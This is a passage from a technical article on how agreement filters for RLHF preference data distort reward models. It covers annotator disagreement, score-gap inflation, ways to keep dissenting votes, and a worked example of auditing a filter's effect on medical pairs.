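| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Reading of an underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," for example, is underspecified, and both responses are reasonable readings of it. One introduces the model as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a database command prompt for the user's input.

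The conclusion that most disagreement comes from taste or from how annotators read the task relies on causes that Zhang and colleagues inferred from the responses, without asking the annotators. They would probably have classed a careless vote between a long and a short response as a disagreement about verbosity. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets. The broad conclusion still looks right, because Yeh and colleagues collected annotators' own explanations on HH-RLHF and traced only 2% of such disagreements to mislabelling.

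### Reward models and judges take sides

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate training example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher. In a strongly diverging pair, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

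| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly diverging | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

The reward models were less confident on pairs that annotators agreed were ties. On contested pairs, though, they were nearly as confident as on pairs with an agreed preference, and on MultiPref they were slightly more confident. Training on all the votes lowered their confidence on every kind of pair but didn't make them much better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. No filter had removed contested pairs here, so the problem comes from the labels and the model rather than from dropping pairs.

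Filters that count human votes single out contested pairs, but a margin filter built on the ordinary reward models in this experiment would remove them no more often than agreed pairs. Margin filters remove pairs with small margins, and a strongly diverging pair had a smaller margin than an agreed pair slightly less than half the time (44% to 49%, depending on the model and dataset). The contested pairs that the filter kept would carry the majority's label.

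Language-model judges behave much like the reward models. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they diverged. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If three judges share this bias toward compliance, they can vote unanimously on a pair that divides people, and an agreement filter will keep it as a clear case.

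### How a unanimous filter changes a 75/25 split

Suppose 75% of people prefer long answers to a certain type of question and 25% prefer short ones. A builder collects many such pairs, asks three randomly chosen people about each, and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. All three prefer the long answer on 42.2% of pairs (0.75³) and the short one on 1.6% (0.25³). The filter therefore keeps 43.8% of the pairs, and the long answer is preferred in 96.4% of those, compared with 75% of votes before filtering.

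The same calculation earlier gave a label precision of 96.4% for three independent judges. The filter has removed errors if the minority votes are mistakes, but if they reflect real differences in taste, it has removed most of the evidence that a quarter of people want something else.

The effect on individual votes is even more lopsided. The filter keeps a vote only if the other two annotators agree with it, so it keeps 56% of the votes for long answers (0.75²) and 6% of the votes for short ones (0.25²).

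A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the original votes would give the long answer a score lead of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Fitted to the filtered data, it gives a lead of

log(0.75³ / 0.25³) = 3 × log(0.75 / 0.25) = 3.30

which is three times the true gap. In general, requiring n unanimous votes multiplies the gap by n, whatever the original split. The table compares other rules for the same population.

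| Rule | Pairs kept | Long answer wins | Score gap | Multiple of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random vote per pair | 100% | 75.0% | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 84.4% | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| All three | 43.8% | 96.4% | 3.30 | 3.0 |
| At least four of five | 64.8% | 97.6% | 3.70 | 3.4 |
| All five | 23.8% | 99.6% | 5.49 | 5.0 |

Majority labels distort the split even when the builder keeps every pair, and adding annotators increases the distortion. With hundreds of votes per pair, the majority label would favor the long answer every time. Using one random vote per pair is the only rule in the table that preserves the split. Requiring at least four votes of five, the best rule for removing errors, more than triples the gap.

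Filtering does less harm to evenly divided questions. If people split 50/50, the filter keeps a quarter of the pairs, and those still favour each side equally often. The model correctly learns a gap of zero, but from fewer examples. If people split 95/5, the filter keeps 86% of the pairs, so it also shifts the dataset towards subjects on which people already agree.

A larger gap doesn't always change what the language model writes. If the constant in DPO's score formula is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, training to the optimum on the true 75/25 split would make it choose the long answer almost every time, even without the filter. The filter makes more difference when the split is narrow: at 55/45, it would raise the model's rate of choosing the majority's answer from 88% to 99.8%. If the reward model is meant to estimate how many people prefer each response,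 the filter distorts that estimate at every split except an even one.

Dropping a whole category of contested pairs distorts what the model learns less than dropping only the pairs in it with split votes. If the builder removes every pair that compares a long answer with a short one, the model learns nothing about length from them, whereas removing only the pairs with dissent teaches it that nearly everybody likes long answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that builders could remove contested pairs or treat them specially, so that the model does not learn a single viewpoint. To follow that advice, a builder has to group similar pairs and count all their votes before filtering.

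### Whose views disappear

No published study seems to measure whose preferences an agreement filter removes from preference data. Two papers from 2026 come close, but both concern the related step of reducing several votes to one winner.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on almost half of the posts. The first three columns of the table come from the test set. The last two are calculated from those counts and show how the test set would change if a filter kept only posts with unanimous labels.

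| Majority label | Posts | Not unanimous | Posts left after a unanimous filter | Share of the data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 594 | 50.5% | 294 | 31% → 30% |
| Offensive | 548 | 67.9% | 176 | 28% → 18% |
| Normal | 782 | 35.5% | 504 | 41% → 52% |

The filter would remove two thirds of the offensive posts but only about a third of the normal ones. A classifier trained on the rest would have relatively few examples of offensive posts, the middle category, whose boundaries people disagree about.

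Many workers who disagreed had evidently read the same passage and set different thresholds, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words workers had highlighted to justify their labels on posts where the votes split between hate speech and offensive. Workers who chose different labels had marked largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for workers who chose the same label.

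The researchers also trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

| Training | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong on hate/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

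Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a failure of all three methods, but accuracy is measured against a single right answer, which on a disputed post is a two-to-one vote. A model that had learned perfectly how people disagree would still lose accuracy. The fall in confidence is more informative, and it suggests that soft labels and separate outputs help a model recognise when a question is contested. The dataset doesn't record the workers' backgrounds, so the minority in the paper's title is a minority of votes and not necessarily a social group.

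In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, rather than making them choose one. A prompt can have more than one acceptable answer. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, could reasonably answer 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

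The 79% shows that people often accept several answers, but not that their acceptances follow cultural lines. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had scattered those acceptances at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of a cultural pattern. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three judges accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

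The study also points to a problem that forced choices cause for filters. If most people accept both responses, a forced vote records small differences in taste or random choices. The filter drops the pair when the votes split, but when they happen to agree, it keeps the pair as if one of the responses were bad. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on training reward models for diverse users, distinguishes two such situations, one where the prompt has several correct answers and one where the responses merely paraphrase each other. The first can produce a contested pair and the second a near tie.

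Testing directly whose views a filter removes would require votes from annotators with known backgrounds. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States, so its pool was narrow even before filtering. PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversation ratings from about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, would suit such a test better. Chua and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Prabhakaran and others in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and a 2026 paper by Ali and others in which the annotators' demographics and the treatment of disagreement both changed how the trained model behaved. Neither paper isolates the effect of discarding pairs. A builder who knows the annotators' backgrounds can calculate what share of each group's votes a filter retains.

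### The case that many votes are not preferences

The argument so far assumes that dissenting annotators have real preferences that filtering would discard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People often answer out of politeness or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

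In PRISM, one participant rated the same exchange, a user saying "Hello" and the model offering help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. This was one of 44 cases the researchers found in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified the cases by reading the content.

| Probable reason for the change | Cases |
|---|---|
| The content gave no basis for a preference | 25 |
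| The person formed a preference on the spot | 14 |
| The person misread or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | 1 |

These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how common genuine preferences are. Greetings are also poor evidence about value judgments. But preference data does contain such prompts, since Yeh and Li found bare greetings among the HelpSteer2 pairs that reward models flagged, and little is lost by dropping them.

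A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Some annotators rated two prompts that made the same request in different words. On three such pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

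If many dissenting votes are of this kind, dropping the pairs loses less than Zhang and colleagues fear. The two positions are partly compatible, because people may have firm tastes about length and format, on which MultiPref annotators often differed, but only vague views about whether a reactor prompt rates 60 or 90. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering on consistency would improve a reward model.

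### Removing annotators instead of pairs

The paper's most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. This filter deletes all of an inconsistent annotator's votes, including those on questions where everyone agrees, but keeps every prompt in the data. A pair filter instead deletes everyone's votes on the dropped pairs and keeps all votes on the rest.

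The paper's appendix casts some doubt on the 18.6% figure. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five people at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone. But drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11, so some of the changes may come from using half the pool.

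The score is also debatable. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random groups of that person's ratings, and does not use repeated questions. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt the same rating therefore counts as more consistent than someone who rates requests for safety advice differently from requests for instructions. A low score may mean that a person judges by topic, which is not obviously better than judging each prompt on its merits.

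The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. It could equally mean that removing the inconsistent half removes the people with more permissive views. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but asking people the same question twice would help to do so.

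The vote share alone doesn't show whether a filter would delete the views of a real minority or noise. Suppose 70% of votes on a type of pair favour long answers. At one extreme, 70% of annotators always prefer long answers and 30% always prefer short ones, so the filter would delete the minority's views. Everyone would repeat their choice if asked again. At the other extreme, every annotator picks the long answer with a probability of 0.7 each time, so the filter would delete noise. Only 58% of choices would then repeat (0.7² + 0.3²).

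Cohen's kappa between people's first and second answers measures where a dataset lies between these extremes. If 85% of choices repeat, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.64. Under this simple model, about 64% of the variation in the votes comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from wavering. In the test of memory-based answers described earlier, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, so it makes sense to calculate kappa separately for each.

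Repeat questions also avoid a problem with removing annotators who disagree with the others, as HelpSteer2's vendor did. Someone who always prefers short answers opposes the majority on every pair of this type, while someone who clicks at random opposes it on only half. Filtering by agreement would therefore remove the person with the firm preference first, whereas filtering by consistency on repeat questions would remove only the random clicker.

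Consistency doesn't prove that a vote is sound. An annotator who never notices false statements will make the same mistake twice. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, for example as "informative" or as "emotionally supportive". Each annotator can be perfectly consistent, and the remedy is a clearer question.

They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If five annotators label 2,000 items each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The relative cost is higher with a large crowd because each person labels fewer items. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 examples each and HelpSteer2's about 75, so 20 repeats per person would add 9% and 27%. With 20 repeats, an annotator who gives the same answer 85% of the time would have a standard error of 8 points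 on that rate. That is enough to spot someone clicking at random but not to rank careful annotators. With a large crowd, it is cheaper to pool the repeats across annotators and estimate consistency for each type of pair.

### Ways to keep dissent in the data

The simplest alternative to dropping contested pairs is to keep every pair with one randomly chosen vote. This takes no extra work and, on average, preserves the split in annotators' votes. *CharacterFlywheel* found that it trained a reward model at least as well as unanimous pairs did. However, it also keeps annotators' mistakes in the data, and nobody can tell afterwards which pairs were contested.

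Over many pairs with a 75/25 split, soft labels and single random votes both average 0.75, so both give the correct fitted score gap, but soft labels give a less noisy one. Soft labels require several votes per pair, and those votes could instead label several times as many pairs once each. A soft label of 0.5 also has the same effect on training whether annotators were indifferent or strongly divided.

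A distributional reward model can separate those two cases. The version by Zhang and colleagues predicts an average score and a spread for each response, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. The researchers count a difference within 0.5 points of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They train the model to match the share of annotators who gave each answer.

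Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3 points, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2 points, only 20% will, while 23% will find the first response significantly better and another 23% the second. An ordinary reward model gives a margin of zero in both cases.

In tests, this model predicted individual votes as accurately as an ordinary one (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). It ranked a strongly diverging pair as more contested than an agreed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model trained on majority labels. A variant that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy on votes. These results are better than guessing, but a filter that relied on them would still misclassify many pairs. The model also needs several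 votes per pair for training, though it can then estimate disagreement on pairs with only one. The developer still has to decide how reinforcement learning should treat a response that some people love and others hate.

Publishing each annotator's votes keeps these options open for other researchers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) call for this in *Position* (not Ghafouri's paper, which has a similar title), along with more careful recruitment of annotators and a mix of ratings and comparisons. A builder who already collects several votes per pair can, at little extra cost, train on the pairs that pass the filter and release the discarded ones with all their votes. Recruiting a representative pool of annotators costs much more, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge this expense but don't estimate it. Publishing detailed information about annotators may also make them easier to identify.

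Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or one model with an output for each group. They then need to know which group each annotator belongs to and collect enough labels from all of them. If a group casts a quarter of 10,000 votes, its model has only 2,500 to learn from. People within a group also disagree, and developers need a rule for combining the scores when the user's group is unknown. Averaging them can bring the original problem back, as the HateXplain results suggest. On disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive", the averaged outputs were right only 24.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on majority labels. Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-served group instead of the average, but then a small group can determine the result for everyone.

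A language model can respond to an underspecified prompt with a clarifying question or with answers to both readings. Developers who reward these responses need to check how the judge scores them, because Zhang and colleagues found that their judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and only 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

The builder can also put the missing preference into the prompt. If the necklace question ends with "answer briefly", most annotators should pick the 53-word response, and if it asks for a detailed comparison, most should pick the 356-word one. The contested pair becomes two clear ones that can both pass an agreement filter. The model then learns to adapt to the request instead of favoring long answers. This requires rewriting prompts and collecting new votes, and it only works when the builder can tell what annotators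 disagreed about.

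## Checking a filter before training on its output

A builder can learn a good deal about a filter before training anything, with a few hundred careful labels and some counting. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a random sample of pairs before filtering.
2. Have experts label pairs that the filter keeps and pairs that it discards, without telling them which are which.
3. Compare the share of pairs kept across topics, languages, response lengths and groups of annotators.
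4. Read discarded pairs and sort them by the reason for the disagreement.
5. Run the filter again with different judges.

These steps check only the labels, so a builder still needs to compare a model trained on the filtered pairs with one trained on a random subset of the same size.

The rest of this section uses a constructed example. A builder has 10,500 labelled pairs, a fifth of them medical, and wants to keep a pair only if three judges all support its label. The builder sets aside 500 pairs at random and filters the other 10,000.

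| Topic | Pairs | Kept | Share kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 1,400 |
| Other | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% | 3,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% | 4,600 |

The medical share of the data falls from 20% to 11%.

### Labelling both sides of the filter

The judges also vote on the 500 pairs the builder set aside, and the filter would keep about 270 of them. Experts then label 200 of the pairs the filter would keep and 200 it would discard. The builder shuffles the two groups together and hides the recorded labels and the judges' votes, because an expert who knows that a pair failed the filter may look for a fault in it. Experts can also answer that neither response is better, and the figures below count those pairs as not right.

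The experts agree with the recorded label on 180 of the kept pairs (90%, give or take 4 points) and 130 of the discarded ones (65%, give or take 7). Weighting the two results by the size of each group gives the precision before filtering:

0.54 × 90% + 0.46 × 65% = 78.5%

The filter therefore raises precision by 11.5 points, to 90%. It also discards 4,600 labels, of which about 2,990 (65%) are correct and 1,610 are incorrect. Auditing only the kept pairs would have measured the 90% precision, but not the improvement or the number of correct labels lost.

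The weighting can change the estimate a lot. *DiagramBank* (2026), a collection of diagrams from scientific papers, describes an audit in which an annotator checked 500 released images without knowing how each had passed the filter. The researchers deliberately sampled more images from the less certain routes, where precision was as low as 72.8%. The annotator approved 442 of the 500 images, or 88.4%, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection is 93.7%.

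Ryu and colleagues' check on the SURE data included both pairs the filter kept and pairs it removed, and *PADMÉ* did the same. Its filter used two judges in sequence, either of which could reject a pair, and human annotators labelled 150 pairs drawn before filtering.

| Stage | Pairs | Label matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 73.3% |
| Removed by the first judge | 36 | 38.9% |
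| Removed by the second judge | 10 | 80.0% |
| Kept by both | 104 | 84.6% |

The first judge was useful. The second removed eight correctly labeled pairs and two mislabeled ones, which raised precision by only 0.4 points. Ten pairs are too few to show whether the second judge is useful, but a builder who saw only the final precision of 84.6% would have had no reason to question it.

The builder can later use the labelled pairs, with the same weights, to test the reward model. But if the builder changes the threshold after seeing the audit, the new precision figure should come from fresh labels.

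### Comparing retention between groups

Measuring the share of each group that passes the filter requires no expert labels. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) used these pass rates to study how a filter for image and text data treated different demographic groups. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset for training models to call software tools, reports that 41.9% to 52.9% of candidate pairs passed, depending on their source.

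A gap in retention could mean that one group has worse labels. The audit can test this, but the 200 kept pairs in the example include only about 22 medical ones, too few for a useful estimate. So the builder labels extra medical pairs until there are 100 kept and 100 dropped. Suppose the original labels are again right for 90% of the kept pairs and 65% of the dropped ones. Then 72.5% of all the medical labels were right before filtering, compared with 80% of the others.

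A perfect filter would have kept 72.5% of the medical pairs and 80% of the others, so worse medical labels explain only a small part of the gap between the actual retention rates of 30% and 60%. The filter keeps 37% of the correct medical labels (540 of 1,450) but 68% of the other correct labels (4,320 of 6,400). Comparing retention of correct labels is fairer than comparing raw retention, which also falls when the filter removes bad labels.

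Comparing a filter's pass rates across groups requires group labels that do not depend on the filter's own mistakes. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied a filter for photographs of construction workers. Photographs of kneeling and bending workers passed at 0.26 to 0.66 times the rate for other workers, depending on how the researchers identified the poses. The researchers excluded an estimate based on the pipeline's own pose labels because uncertain joint positions could cause both a rejection and a wrong pose label. They also advise checking group labels by hand on both sides of the filter.

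For preference pairs, the safest approach is to assign topics from the prompt alone, without the committee's judges. The builder should also compare retention at more than one threshold. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of web page filters, examined separately whose pages remain when a filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages and whose are lost when it removes only the lowest-scoring ones.

A length check should cover each type of pair separately, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal dataset with many pairs that set an answer against a refusal. When the supplied documents contained the answer, the chosen response averaged 94 tokens (short pieces of text) and the rejected refusal 11. When the documents did not contain it, the chosen refusal averaged 12 tokens and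 the rejected answer 104. Within either type, a model could learn to favor the chosen response largely from length alone.

### When annotators change during the work

Comparing groups of annotators assumes that each person judges consistently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may change what annotators prefer, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no results yet, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference labelling.

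A filter might miss a shift in preferences caused by strain on annotators. If 20% of votes come from annotators under strain, and strain raises their preference for one kind of response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. Annotators who share a workload may also shift in the same direction, in which case their votes still agree and an agreement filter keeps them.

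Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether labels drift with time on task, with the share of recent prompts that were distressing, or after changes to the instructions, the models or the vendor's policies. The comparison has to hold the topic and model version constant, since a run of harder prompts could also change the labels. If the labels then stay stable, the hypothesis loses support. A builder who records timestamps and anonymous annotator numbers can run these checks and also look at retention over time.

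The pilot they propose measures the emotional style of trained models, so it would not settle the question. They acknowledge that linking a change in labels to annotators' state requires data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

### Reading the discarded pairs

Next, the builder reads the 200 discarded pairs in the audit and the experts' comments, then sorts the pairs by the four reasons for disagreement. The last column scales the constructed counts up to all 4,600 discarded pairs.

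| Reason | Audited pairs | All discards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pair, label right | 130 | 2,990 |
| Mislabelled | 36 | 828 |
| Near tie | 20 | 460 |
| Contested | 14 | 322 |

Flipping the labels on all the discarded pairs would be a bad idea, since only 36 of the 200 labels are reversed. The near ties can be left out, and soft labels may suit the contested pairs. Most of the loss from filtering is in the hard pairs, and an expert could recover many of them.

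Reading even a small sample can reveal faults that an overall error rate hides. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), the researchers read 60 legal cases by hand, 20 from each of three parts of their data, and each part needed a different correction. In one part, 19 of the 20 labels were right. In another, about 20% were wrong because the labelling had confused who won with matters such as whose motion the court was deciding. In the third, five summaries contained invented facts, and four of the five had a positive label, so a model could have learned to predict the label from the invented facts.

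Experts should read some of the kept pairs too. For *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on extracting chemical structures from images, a chemist reviewed 400 released labels without knowing how strongly the extraction methods had agreed. The review exposed a type of malformed output that the filter had let through, and a search found 20 examples among 6,320 labels. The weaker of the two agreement levels was also 24 points more precise in this review than on the papers used to set the thresholds, so the same level of agreement can correspond to different precision in different collections.

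### Repeating the filter with other judges

Running a second committee shows which filtering decisions depend on the choice of judges. Suppose three judges from other model families keep 900 medical pairs in the constructed example, including 500 of the 600 that the first committee kept. The 400 pairs that only the new committee keeps are good candidates for expert review, and the 100 that only the first committee keeps are also worth checking.

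Franzone and colleagues ran a check of this kind using 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question from six different sets of documents, and a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the 2,400 responses. The researchers compared responses in pairs, checking in order whether each one appropriately answered or refused, was supported by the documents, was correct and was complete. The first difference decided the winner. They discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 possible pairs.

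They then had three more judges label all 2,400 responses and rebuilt the pairs from the new labels. The chosen response stayed the same in 1,119 pairs (91.7%) and changed to the other one in 15 (1.2%). The remaining 86 apparently became ties.

Most of this stability comes from easy decisions. In 957 of the pairs, one response answered the question and the other refused, and 99.8% of those pairs kept the same preferred response. Readers can calculate the rate for the remaining pairs from the published counts.

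| What decided the pair | Pairs | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Answering or refusing | 957 | 955 (99.8%) |
| Support, correctness or completeness | 263 | about 164 (62%) |

Under the new judges, more than a third of the pairs that depend on answer quality therefore no longer had a preferred answer or had the opposite one. At most 15 of the 263 reversed, so the main problem is that judges disagree about whether there is a difference. A builder who needs those pairs should not rely on the 91.7% figure.

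The check also covers only the pairs that the first judge's labels produced. Other judges may have found a clear winner in some of the 2,380 discarded ties, but Franzone and colleagues don't report how many. Agreement between judges doesn't show that the labels are legally right either. Franzone and colleagues call for legal experts to validate a sample.

### Repairing the loss of medical pairs

The builder in the constructed example now knows that the filter discards an unusually large share of medical pairs and that most of those discarded pairs have correct labels. There are three obvious fixes.

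The builder lowers the threshold and keeps medical pairs that two of the three judges support, which adds 600 pairs. Experts label 100 of these and find that 75 have the right label. The medical share returns to 20%, but the number of medical pairs without a right label rises from 60 to 210. The extra audit takes about 17 hours at ten minutes per pair.

With a quota, the builder fixes the medical share at 20% and adjusts the data to fit. Filling the quota with the next-best medical pairs gives the same result as lowering the threshold. Cutting the other pairs from 4,800 to 2,400 at random keeps precision at 90% but loses another 2,160 correct labels and adds no medical data. A quota is risky because it doesn't limit how many bad labels are let in to reach the target.

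Experts review all 1,400 medical pairs that the filter discarded, which takes 233 hours. If these pairs were discarded for the same mix of reasons as the others, 1,162 of them have one response that is better than the other. Experts who are right 95% of the time label about 1,104 of those correctly, and the builder drops the rest of the 1,400.

The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for equivalent clean labels, which is only a rough guide.

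| Treatment | Pairs kept | Medical share | Precision, all | Precision, medical | Equivalent clean medical labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 20% | 78.5% | 72.5% | 405 |
| Original filter | 5,400 | 11% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 384 |
| Lower medical threshold | 6,000 | 20% | 88.5% | 82.5% | 507 |
| Quota, other pairs cut | 3,000 | 20% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 384 |
| Expert labels | 6,562 | 27% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 1,321 |

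By this measure, the original filter did slightly more harm than good on medical pairs, even though it raised their precision by 17.5 points. The lower threshold is the best low-effort fix here. However, if only 65% of the added labels had been right, the last column would show 363, and leaving those pairs out would have been better. The expert labels are worth the 233 hours if the model will answer medical questions.

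When language models write the responses, the builder can also generate new ones for prompts whose pairs failed. *PADMÉ*'s pipeline retried each failed pair up to twice. Pairs about an agent's friendliness passed on 70% of attempts and pairs about its clarity on 52%, but the final dataset contained 95% of the planned friendliness pairs and 84% of the planned clarity pairs.

### What the documentation should state

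Anyone who uses a filtered dataset needs to know who voted, what the threshold was, how much the filter kept, what an audit found, and whether the discarded pairs are available.

To check a filter, users need to know how many judges voted on each pair, not just the size of the committee. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* describes a panel of three judges, but they could abstain, and 4,223 of the 10,511 released pairs rest on a single judge's vote. One judge picked a winner in 92.7% of the released pairs and another in 18.6%. Users can see this because the researchers released every judge's verdict and sorted the pairs by the number of judges who made a choice. All the models they tested scored 20 to 26 points lower on the single-judge pairs than on the unanimous ones, so one overall score would have been hard to interpret.

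Coverage is most useful when the documentation also explains why pairs were removed. *TOUMAII* reports 9,648,704 candidate pairs, of which the filter kept 46.8%, and counts the pairs that each rule removed. The most common reason for removal was that the scoring method found no difference between the rejected response and the reference answer.

Researchers often delete the material they reject. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses two annotators for each item in a 1,000-item test set and an adjudicator to settle disputes. Before release, the researchers remove the rejected items, the adjudicator's notes and any information that identifies annotators. Removing identifying information protects the annotators, but without the rejected items nobody else can check what the review excluded.

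If the builder in the constructed example chose the lower medical threshold, the documentation could contain this entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Committee | Three judges, with model versions and prompts |
| Threshold | All three judges support the label; two of three for medical pairs |
| Coverage | 6,000 of 10,000 pairs; 60% of medical pairs and 60% of others |
| Audit of the original filter | 90% of 200 kept labels right (±4 points); 65% of 200 discarded labels right (±7 points) |
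| Audit of the added medical pairs | 75% of 100 labels right (±8 points) |
| Discarded pairs | All 4,000 released in a separate file, with each judge's vote |
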